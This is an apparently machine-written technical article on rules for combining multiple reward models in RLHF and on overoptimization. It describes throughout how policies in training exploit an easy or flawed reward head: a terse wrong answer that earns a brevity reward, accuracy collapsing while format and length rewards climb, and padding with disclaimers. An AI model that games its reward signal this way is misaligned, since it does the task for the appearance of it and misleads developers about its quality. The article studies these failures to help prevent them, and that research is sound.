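# Rules for Combining Several Reward Models, and How Policies Exploit the Weakest One

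## Several learned evaluators and one training signal

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to shape how it answers. The model writes responses, an evaluator scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. One evaluator rarely covers everything the developers care about, so they often use several, such as separate ones for correctness, safety, tone and length. Training needs a single number per response, so the developers have to choose a rule for merging the scores. The choice matters most when the model can easily raise one score while the others stay low.

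The *policy* is the model in training, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Each evaluator is a *reward head*, which may be a separate model, one output of a shared model or a programmed check. A response's *reward profile* is the set of scores it gets from all the heads, and the *combination rule* turns that profile into the training signal. The *true reward* is what the designers want, and no head measures it perfectly.

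### From human preferences to a trained policy

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: training a model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the first model against the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes an influential version. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

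The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one score instead of a next word. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The loss on a comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any difference in score to a probability. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point of a learned score is arbitrary. With one reward model this hardly matters. With several it does, because a rule that compares correctness with tone needs the two scores to share a scale, and nothing in this loss supplies one.

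Reward models also match human preferences only roughly. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

Two algorithms dominate the last step, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each response's reward with a forecast from a second network, the value model. It makes responses that score above the forecast more probable and those that score below it less probable, keeping each update small. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the value model is often as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory.

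Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$ in a group with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, its *advantage*, the number used to update the policy, is $(r_i - \bar r)/s$; some versions do not divide by $s$. A response with a reward of 0.6 therefore becomes more probable in a group that averages 0.4 and less probable in a group that averages 0.8.

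Developers often add a brake to either algorithm. They subtract from the reward a cost for moving away from the starting model:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the *KL penalty*. OpenAI added it to InstructGPT specifically to limit exploitation of the reward model. More recently, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in domains such as mathematics, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports neither overoptimization nor instability after dropping the penalty. Both projects rely heavily on programmed checks of the answer, which are probably harder to fool than a learned score, so their results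 may not apply to a policy that trains on learned heads.

### Overoptimization

A reward model is a proxy for the true reward, and training reinforces whatever raises the proxy score. Overoptimization is continuing to train after increases in the proxy score begin to come with decreases in the true reward. It differs from overfitting, which comes from training data too narrow for the final test. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes overoptimization as relying too heavily on an external signal that at best correlates with the goal.

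Measuring the effect with people is expensive, because detecting small differences in quality takes many ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by replacing human raters with a large reward model. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The paper used these labels to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimization. Later experiments on combination rules have repeatedly used this design.

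The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed for a while and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and the second is for reinforcement learning with PPO. Roughly, $\alpha$ captures the early gain and $\beta$ the decay. This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The curves peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ respectively, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further before optimisation starts to do harm. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000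 barely beat chance.

Noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for lucky noise, so the gold score grows more slowly than the proxy, but it still grows. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers for this reason in other experiments.

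The KL penalty slowed the policy's drift from the starting model, but at any given distance from that model the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings. A more basic limit is that the design captures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model's labels and what people really want.

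Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much more preference data helps. In their theory, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Their experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses without training a policy, and the results closely fit the predicted dependence on $M$. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

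### Why use several heads, and what "several" can mean

A single preference score hides the choice between conflicting goals. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user during InstructGPT's training, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Separate heads make such conflicts explicit, and the combination rule has to resolve them. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) note in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that developers can also retrain or replace one head without changing the others. However, each head stops being a good guide at a different point in training, so no single stopping point suits them all.

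Mixed signals of this sort are now common. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. These measure different qualities, whereas an *ensemble* is a set of reward models that all estimate the same quality. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) typically trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed.

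Taking the minimum has a different effect in an ensemble, whose members all score the same quality, than across heads that score different qualities. In an ensemble, disagreement is evidence of error, and using the lowest score protects the policy's training as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the response. A tone head and a correctness head can disagree when both are right, since a rude, correct answer should score low on tone and high on correctness. The tone head's score therefore can't reveal a mistake by the correctness head, and good results for the minimum over an ensemble are only weak evidence that it will work over different qualities.

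People also confuse two ways a head can be "weak". A *flawed* head gives high scores for a quality that is absent, like a helpfulness model that rewards length instead of substance. A *valid but easy* head is accurate about what it measures but much easier to satisfy than the others. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give a clear example of the second. They trained a small model on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the model answered 1, in eight tokens; the correct answer is 4. The brevity head made no error, since the answer was short.

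The two faults need different repairs. More preference data or a larger reward model may fix a flawed head, but making a token counter more accurate does not make it harder to satisfy. Neither weakness has much to do with whether a head scores low. The lowest-scoring head, which sets the combined reward under a minimum rule, is called the *binding head*, and it may well be the most reliable one.

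### Five rules and three responses

The main combination rules fit in a line each:

- A **weighted sum** multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results.
- A **minimum** uses only the lowest score.
- A **strict priority ordering** ranks responses by the first head and consults the second only to break ties.
- A **gate** pays one reward only when another has reached a set level. In the softer version that Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, use, a secondary score counts as it stands if the main score is at least one half, and otherwise can't exceed the main score.
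- A **constraint** maximises one quantity while holding a head's average score above a floor, below a ceiling or at a target.

In this example, two heads score correctness and tone from 0 to 1. Response A scores (0.6, 0.6), which is decent on both. Response B scores (0.3, 1.0) because it is charming but mostly wrong. The example first compares A and B, assuming that the heads are accurate. It then adds response C, which scores (0.9, 0.65) although its true correctness is 0.2. C is a confident, well-laid-out mistake of a kind the correctness head has never learned to detect. For simplicity, the floor described below applies to each response separately, and the rule then picks the response with the best tone among those that meet the floor.

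| Rule | A | B | C | Choice from A and B | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.55 | B | C |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 | A | C |
| Correctness first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | A | C |
| Correctness at least 0.5, then tone | 0.6 | fails the floor | 0.65 | A | C |

The choice of rule decides whether A or B wins. B exploits the tone head, which is valid but easy to score well on, and only the sum lets perfect tone make up for poor correctness. Changing the weights would fix this case. If they add to one, A wins once correctness has more than 4/7 of the total weight. But that threshold depends on the scores, and a policy can keep producing new trade-offs. The other three rules block this trade-off without tuning the weights. A gate that rewards tone only when correctness is at least 0.5 would also block it.

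None of this helps against C, which outscores A on both heads. Any rule that favors higher scores on every head must prefer C to A, whatever its weights, priorities or floors. Taking the minimum doesn't correct for the inflated correctness score, because C's lower score is for tone, at 0.65, and that score is accurate. A second *correctness* model would be useful here. If it scored C at 0.25 and agreed with the first model about A and B, using the lower correctness score would make the minimum, the ordering and the floor select A again, and the sum select B. C would still win if the second model made the same error as the first.

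With only the two original heads, a ceiling that rejects any response scoring above 0.7 on either head excludes C, whose correctness score is too high. The ceiling has to reject such responses outright, because capping credit at 0.7 would turn C into (0.7, 0.65), which still beats A under all four rules. Constraints in actual training usually apply to averages, however, so a policy could meet a correctness ceiling of 0.7 while giving C a third of the time and A otherwise.

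One drawback of the ceiling is that it also rejects B for a tone score that B fully deserved. A more serious problem is that the reward profiles give no reason to choose 0.7. Choosing the number requires knowing where the correctness head stops being reliable, which Moskovitz and colleagues call its *proxy point*. They could locate such points only by checking responses against a separate measure of true quality.

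## What sums, products and minimums reward

Every combination rule determines how far one head's score can fall, when another's rises, before the combined reward drops. A policy *inflates* a head when it raises that head's score without a matching rise in the true reward. Depending on the rule, an inflated score can offset large losses on other heads or almost no loss at all.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum pays $\sum_i w_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the score from head $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose the policy changes a response in a way that adds $d$ to head $j$ and takes $\ell$ from head $i$. The reward changes by $w_j d - w_i \ell$, so the change pays whenever

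$$\ell < \frac{w_j}{w_i}\, d.$$

This rate is the same at every score, so an extra point for tone adds as much to the total for a polite response as for a rude one. If every head runs from 0 to 1, good weights can limit the damage. For example, if correctness is either 0 or 1 and has a larger weight than all the other heads combined, no wrong answer can outscore a right one. But learned scores usually have no upper limit, and then no choice of positive weights rules out the trade. If $w_i$ is multiplied by ten, the policy must raise head $j$ ten times as far to offset the same loss on head $i$. Whether it can depends on the KL penalty and on how easily head $j$ inflates.

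*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a tool-using agent, describes a typical case. The reward added a grounding bonus to a correctness score and subtracted penalties for cost, redundancy and number of actions. The bonus and penalties applied whether or not the answer was correct. The sum produced better behavior than correctness alone, but it rewarded each trait of a good agent separately without requiring them all, and the model later exploited this.

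In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because a gain of about 0.70 in format and length outweighed the 0.17 loss in accuracy. The format and length rewards were valid, but easy to earn. A correct answer with the same format and length would have scored 3 instead of 2, so wrong answers were never the best available, though they were an easy improvement on what the policy was doing at the time.

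Even when no score is inflated, a weighted sum can fail to select a compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose one head scores helpfulness, another scores safety, and a user asks a risky question. A full answer scores (1, 0), a refusal scores (0, 1), and a careful partial answer scores (0.45, 0.45). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the partial answer totals 0.45. The better of the other two totals the larger of $w$ and $1-w$, which is at least 0.5, so no weights select the partial answer.

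A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the partial answer on both heads. Judged by averages, the sum lost nothing by passing over the partial answer. Averages are a sensible standard for length or cost, where a short answer can make up for a long one, but they work poorly for safety, because half the users would get the unsafe answer. With equal weights, every mix of full answers and refusals earns 0.5, so something else, such as the KL penalty, determines the proportions.

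### The log-sigmoid transformation

One remedy is to pay less for each further point as a score rises. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a rule of this kind from an explicit goal. They wanted the policy to produce the responses that the starting model would produce, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, that means reweighting the starting model's probabilities by the chance that each response is good:

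$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The exponent controls how strongly the reweighting acts. Now compare this with the policy that maximises a reward $u$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. A standard result gives that policy as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The two match if $u = \log p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The model behind the reward model's loss already supplies the probability of that, so

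$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary zero point of a learned score, even if the zero point shifts from prompt to prompt.

The slope of this function is about 0.88 at two points below the reference and 0.007 at five points above it. Training therefore puts nearly full pressure on raising a head's score when it is low and almost none when it is high. If two responses beat the reference with probability 0.99 and 0.999, few people would notice a difference between them. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw score still multiplies the relative probability of the second by ten, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by 1.01.

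With several heads, the rule adds the transformed scores. A sum of log probabilities is the log of a product, so the total is the log probability that the response is good on every head, a logical AND. This assumes that, for a given prompt and response, whether people judge the response good on one quality doesn't depend on how they judge it on another. Without that assumption, the heads' separate probabilities don't determine the joint probability.

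Wang and colleagues compare the transformed sum with a raw sum using two responses. One beats each reference with probability 0.9, and the other beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores add up to the same total for both responses, but the transformed sum favors the balanced one by a factor of about 1.8, the ratio of $0.9 \times 0.9$ to $0.45 \times 0.99$.

The transformation limits the gain from inflating a head's score, but only above the reference. If two heads both sit at their references, inflating one without limit adds at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the reward. That offsets a fall of about 1.1 points on the other head, whereas in an equally weighted raw sum, unlimited inflation could offset a fall of any size. Well below the reference, the slope is close to 1 and the rule behaves like an ordinary sum. A policy that finds an easy way to raise a head from ten points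 below its reference to the reference still gains 9.3. The rule also gives full credit to a bad response that a flawed head rates as good.

If the reference is too high, almost every response falls on the straight part of the curve and the transformation has almost no effect, while a reference that is too low makes the reward level off before the policy has improved. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. Lowering one head's reference makes its reward level off sooner and shifts optimization pressure to the other heads, so the references replace the weights as the way to balance the heads.

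The experiments used reward models with 220 million parameters to train a small PaLM 2 model. With a single head, the transformed reward beat the raw one at every distance from the starting model. It also made the trained model less likely to format answers as lists, which the helpfulness model overrated, and to tell users to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer, which the harmlessness model overrated. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw reward.

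In the test with both heads, a response counted as a win if a larger evaluator model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings of the raw sum and reported the best. The transformed sum still won more often, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of up to 191 samples. It did so even when the policy was still close to the starting model and there was little exploitation to prevent, which suggests that the AND effect itself helps. However, the test favors the transformed sum because its win criterion closely resembles the goal the rule was derived from. The evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their errors.

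### The Inada-inspired transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, started from economics instead. The Inada conditions describe a consumer for whom the first piece of bread is worth an enormous amount and the thousandth almost nothing. With the settings that did best in their search, the transformation of a score $r$ with threshold $\tau$ is

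$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau, \\ 2\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

Five points above the threshold the slope is 1/6, far more than the log-sigmoid's 0.007, and the logarithm grows without limit. Inflating a head's score therefore keeps raising the combined reward, but by less and less. If both heads use the transformation, one must rise about 6.4 points above its threshold to offset a shortfall of one point on the other, and about 54 points to offset a shortfall of two. Below the threshold the formula is a straight line instead of the steepening curve of the Inada conditions, so when two heads both fall short, the rule is an ordinary sum again.

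The main experiment transformed only the harmlessness score and added raw helpfulness to it. A policy that inflates helpfulness therefore still gains a full point of combined reward for each added point, which offsets a loss of half a point of harmlessness below the threshold. The transformation mainly discourages the policy from increasing harmlessness more than necessary. The policy and both reward models were versions of Gemma 2B, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model compared the results with those of a plain sum. The win rates below exclude ties.

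| Version of the transformation | Harmlessness win rate | Ties on harmlessness | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Diminishing returns only | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Steeper penalty only | 65% | 52% | 60% |

The plain sum led to obvious exploitation. When asked about hot dog toppings, the model added a smiley and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. The complete transformation removed such padding in the published examples. But the steeper penalty achieved much of the improvement without diminishing returns, and diminishing returns without the penalty led to evasive answers. The evasiveness is odd, because reducing the reward for extra harmlessness should push the model more toward helpfulness. Differences between training runs may explain part of it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tuned their own rule but left the baseline sum unweighted, and doubling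 the weight on harmlessness might have closed some of the gap.

### Products and geometric means

A product rewards proportional changes, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. If two scores start at 0.5 and one rises to 1, the other can fall to 0.25 without lowering the product, or to 0 without lowering an equally weighted sum. When all scores lie between 0 and 1, the product cannot exceed the lowest score, so a policy cannot fully compensate for a low score by inflating the others.

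Raw learned scores can be negative, and two negative scores multiply to a positive reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the factor that multiplies correctness to be positive and bounded. It multiplies a pass-or-fail check by a second model's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the response, and trains that model alongside the policy. On number puzzles with a deliberately flawed checker, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with this combined reward, while a policy trained on the checker alone ended up exploiting it. The comparison shows that adding a second model that penalizes the exploit helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

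*SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared multiplying three scores with averaging them, using a model that answers questions about images. The scores measure whether the model was right to reason at length before answering, how good its reasoning was, and whether its answer was correct. The product beat the average by 3.3 points on the MathVision benchmark (49.4 against 46.1), 3.1 on LogicVista and 2.3 on MMMU. According to Shu and colleagues, the product did better because under the average a correct answer could make up for poor reasoning. Their full reward is less strict than a pure product, because the reasoning score is an average of three checks, and a reward for correct formatting, with a weight of 0.1, sits outside the product.

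Products fail when responses rarely succeed on every head at once. Suppose a policy passes each of three independent pass-or-fail checks 20% of the time. Only 0.8% of its responses get a nonzero reward, and only about 6% of groups of eight contain such a response. In the other groups every reward is zero, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which scores the individual steps of a model's reasoning, avoids this with factors that never reach zero. Each factor is $1 - \lambda q$, where $q$ is the share of steps with a particular fault and $\lambda$ is less than 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a response in which every step has the fault loses half its reward. This brings back some compensation, because a large enough gain on another factor can now make up for the loss.

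A weighted geometric mean, $R = \prod_i r_i^{w_i}$ with weights that add to one, has slope $w_i R / r_i$ with respect to head $i$'s score. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) derives the equal-weight case for the probabilities of successive tokens. With equal weights and scores of (0.9, 0.1), the slope is nine times as large for the lower head as for the higher one. The equal-weight version ranks single responses exactly as a product does, but the two can rank policies differently when rewards are averaged over many responses. A policy that always scores (0.5, 0.5) averages 0.25 under the product and 0.5 under the geometric mean. A policy that alternates between (1, 1) and (0, 0) averages 0.5 under both. The product therefore favors the less consistent policy, while the geometric mean rewards both equally.

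*OneTrans-GSR* (ByteDance, 2026) applies a geometric mean to a shopping recommender, with heads for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. The policy proposes 32 lists of items for each request. Training rescales each head's scores to run from 0 to 1 across those lists, with a floor of 0.0001 so that one bad score can't reduce the reward to zero. If the four weights are equal, a list that comes last on one head gets a tenth of the reward it would get for coming first on that head, however small the gap was before rescaling.

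The geometric mean gave estimated gains of 7.7% on clicks, 31.3% on orders and 28.7% on sales value over the lists that the previous system had shown. GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each head before adding, gave 14.9%, 25.2% and 10.5%. The geometric mean did better on orders and sales and GDPO did better on clicks, but the results varied widely between days. These are reward-model estimates, so they can't reveal exploitation. A version of the same recommender trained against a single reward model had a higher estimated sales gain than one trained against an ensemble (33.7% versus 28.7%), but a smaller real gain per user in a live test (1.41% versus 2.63%).

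### Minimums

With the minimum, a high score on one head cannot make up for a low score on another within the same response. The slope is 1 for the lowest-scoring head and 0 for the others, so only the lowest-scoring head trains the policy. From scores of (0.3, 0.9), inflating the second score leaves the reward unchanged, while inflating the first raises the reward by the same amount until it reaches 0.9. An easy head that already scores high is therefore harmless, but a flawed head that scores lowest is dangerous because all the optimization pressure falls on it.

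The minimum's lack of slope on every head but the lowest is also a weakness. The profiles (0.3, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.35) earn the same reward, so the policy can lose most of its score on the second head before the reward falls. The minimum also treats main and auxiliary rewards alike, and Li and colleagues found that equal treatment can sacrifice the main task to an easy auxiliary reward.

Scaling causes more trouble for a minimum than for a sum. If two responses score (2, 3) and (1, 5), the minimum selects the first. A learned score's zero point is arbitrary, so we can subtract 4 from the second head's scores. The responses then score (2, −1) and (1, 1), and the minimum selects the second. The subtraction lowers both sums by 4, so their order doesn't change. If one head's scores run far below the rest, that head always sets the minimum and the others have no effect. Measuring each score against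 a reference response, as Wang and colleagues do, would put the heads on a common scale, although someone still has to choose comparable references.

Noise biases the minimum downward, because the lowest of several noisy scores is often one with an unlucky error. For two heads with equal true scores and independent normal errors of standard deviation $s$, the average minimum is $s/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56s$, below the true score. The bias shrinks as the true scores move apart, so the policy can increase its average reward by raising only the higher score. With $s = 0.2$, true scores of (0.5, 0.5) give an average minimum of 0.39, while true scores of (0.45, 1) give 0.45. The second pair gets the higher average reward although its weaker score is lower. The policy can gain at most $0.56s$ this way, so the effect is modest when the heads are accurate.

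### Averaging before or after the minimum

A rule can take the minimum for each response and then average, or average each head over many responses and then take the minimum. The order can change which policy scores higher. The earlier policy that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a minimum of 0 on each response, so its average of minimums is 0. Each head averages 0.5, so its minimum of averages is 0.5. A policy that always scores (0.4, 0.4) gets 0.4 either way, so it beats the alternating policy only under the first rule.

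Reinforcement learning researchers have made the same error before, with rewards over time instead of heads. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method meant to maximise the average of the highest reward in a sequence of actions. It swapped the two operations and in effect optimised the highest average reward.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, deliberately use the minimum of the average rewards for different groups of people. Their method sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices and then refitting the models. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

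In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced positive, short ones. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. On one dataset, the max-min policy beat the base model 57.8% of the time by one group's preferences and 55.6% by the other's. The policy trained with a single reward model, using data in which the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, beat the base model 56.0% and 45.0% of the time. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the ten-point gap for the smaller group is about five answers.

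These results don't apply to heads that score different qualities. Each group's reward is its overall judgment of a response, so a policy that pleases each group half the time may be a fair compromise. But a policy that is helpful but unsafe half the time, and safe but useless the rest, serves nobody well. Also, if the policy can mix freely between responses, the one that maximises the minimum of averages also maximises some weighted sum of the same heads. Within a single response, as in any sum, an inflated score on one head can then offset a loss on another, at a rate set by training rather than by the developers.

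## Strict priorities, gates and constraints

Sums, products and minimums treat all heads alike, apart from any weights, while strict priority orderings, gates and constraints give them different roles. These last three limit what a policy gains by inflating an easy secondary score, but they depend heavily on the head that has priority.

### Lexicographic ordering

Researchers call a strict priority ordering *lexicographic* because dictionaries sort words this way, by the first letter and then, among words that share it, by the second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to whole policies. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the average total score that policy $\pi$ earns from head $i$, where head 1 is the most important. Start with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies and narrow it one head at a time:

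$$\Pi_i = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i \Big\}.$$

The slack $\epsilon_i$ is how much reward on head $i$ the developers will give up to improve lower-priority heads. Suppose three policies average (0.80, 0.30), (0.79, 0.90) and (0.60, 1.00) on correctness and tone. With zero slack, only the first passes the correctness stage. With a slack of 0.02, the second also passes and is chosen for its higher tone score. The third fails the correctness stage in both cases, despite its perfect tone score.

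The definition measures slack from the best available policy, which avoids the cycles that pairwise comparisons can produce. Suppose a rule instead compared policies in pairs and treated correctness scores within 0.1 of each other as tied. Among policies with (correctness, tone) scores of (0.50, 0.9), (0.58, 0.6) and (0.66, 0.3), the first would beat the second on tone, the second would beat the third on tone, and the third would beat the first on correctness, so every policy would lose to another. When slack is measured from the best correctness score, 0.66, the first policy is excluded for being more than 0.1 below it, and the second beats the third on tone.

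One of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms extends Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a language model, the state would be the prompt and the text so far, and the action would be the next token. The lexicographic version keeps one estimate per head and repeats four steps:

1. Keep the actions whose $Q_1$ is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best.
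2. Among those, keep the actions whose $Q_2$ is within $\tau$ of the best, and continue down the list of heads.
3. Pick at random from the actions that remain, or occasionally from all actions, to explore.
4. Observe the next state $s'$ and move each $Q_i(s,a)$ toward $r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$, where $\gamma_i$ discounts later rewards.

The maximum in step 4 covers only the actions that survive the heads above $i$. Otherwise the tone estimate would include the value of future actions that the correctness head rules out.

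Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, the algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink suitably. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. They call this last condition quite strong because the gap usually can't be known in advance. For any other tolerance, they prove only that the eventual loss on each of the top two heads is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 1, out of a possible total of 100 if the reward at each step is at most 1.

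A language model has too many states for a table of estimates. Skalse and colleagues therefore also give a version for methods such as PPO. This version maximises the first head, records the level reached, and then maximises the second head while holding the first near that level. Their convergence proof for PPO assumes two-layer networks, so it doesn't cover large language models.

### Ties, bins and thresholds

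With zero slack, the lower heads almost never affect the ranking if the top head gives continuous scores. If two responses score 0.8137 and 0.8136 for correctness, they are not tied, so the rule ranks the first one higher regardless of tone, even if the gap is noise.

A pass-or-fail check has the opposite effect because it often produces ties. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 40% of prompts produced a mix of right and wrong answers late in GRPO training. On the rest, all answers tie on correctness, so the lower-priority rewards determine the whole ranking.

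One method ranks each group of responses by correctness, then by length, then by a reward model's preference. Exact lengths would rarely tie, so the method sorts correct answers into length bins. With bins of 500 tokens, answers of 1,010 and 1,490 tokens tie, and the reward model's preference determines their order. The bin edges are arbitrary, though. Answers of 1,490 and 1,510 tokens fall into different bins, so the shorter one ranks higher even if the reward model prefers the longer one.

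Niu and colleagues then turn the ranking into a reward. In one variant, each response earns 1 or 0 for correctness plus a capped bonus for its rank. If the cap is below 1, no wrong answer can outscore a right one. But when every answer in a group is wrong, they all tie on correctness and length, so the reward model alone determines which wrong answer is reinforced. Lowering the cap doesn't help if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because the cap then cancels out. Niu and colleagues limit the advantage a wrong answer can receive to contain the problem. Their method outperformed standard GRPO in mathematics and logic and used the fewest tokens of the methods they compared. However, it also used a new kind of reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ordering.

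Thresholds are another way to create ties. In Tercan and Prabhu (2024), *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, every head except the last has a threshold $t_i$, and policies are compared on $\min(J_i, t_i)$ instead of $J_i$. All policies above the threshold tie, and the next head breaks the tie. A threshold is absolute, like arriving within 30 minutes, whereas a slack is relative, like arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. A threshold on a learned score therefore requires the score's scale to be meaningful. One candidate for the threshold is the head's proxy point.

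Tercan and Prabhu showed that Q-learning with thresholds can fail on very simple tasks. In their maze, the first priority is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The agent receives the first priority's reward only at the goal, and the threshold equals that reward. If the algorithm discounts later rewards, every action except the last step into the goal falls below the threshold. The agent then chooses almost every move by the first priority and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold, because the agent could still reach the goal later. The agent then chooses only by the second priority and can avoid bad tiles forever without reaching the goal. The threshold is meant for the total over a whole episode, but the algorithm applies it separately in each state.

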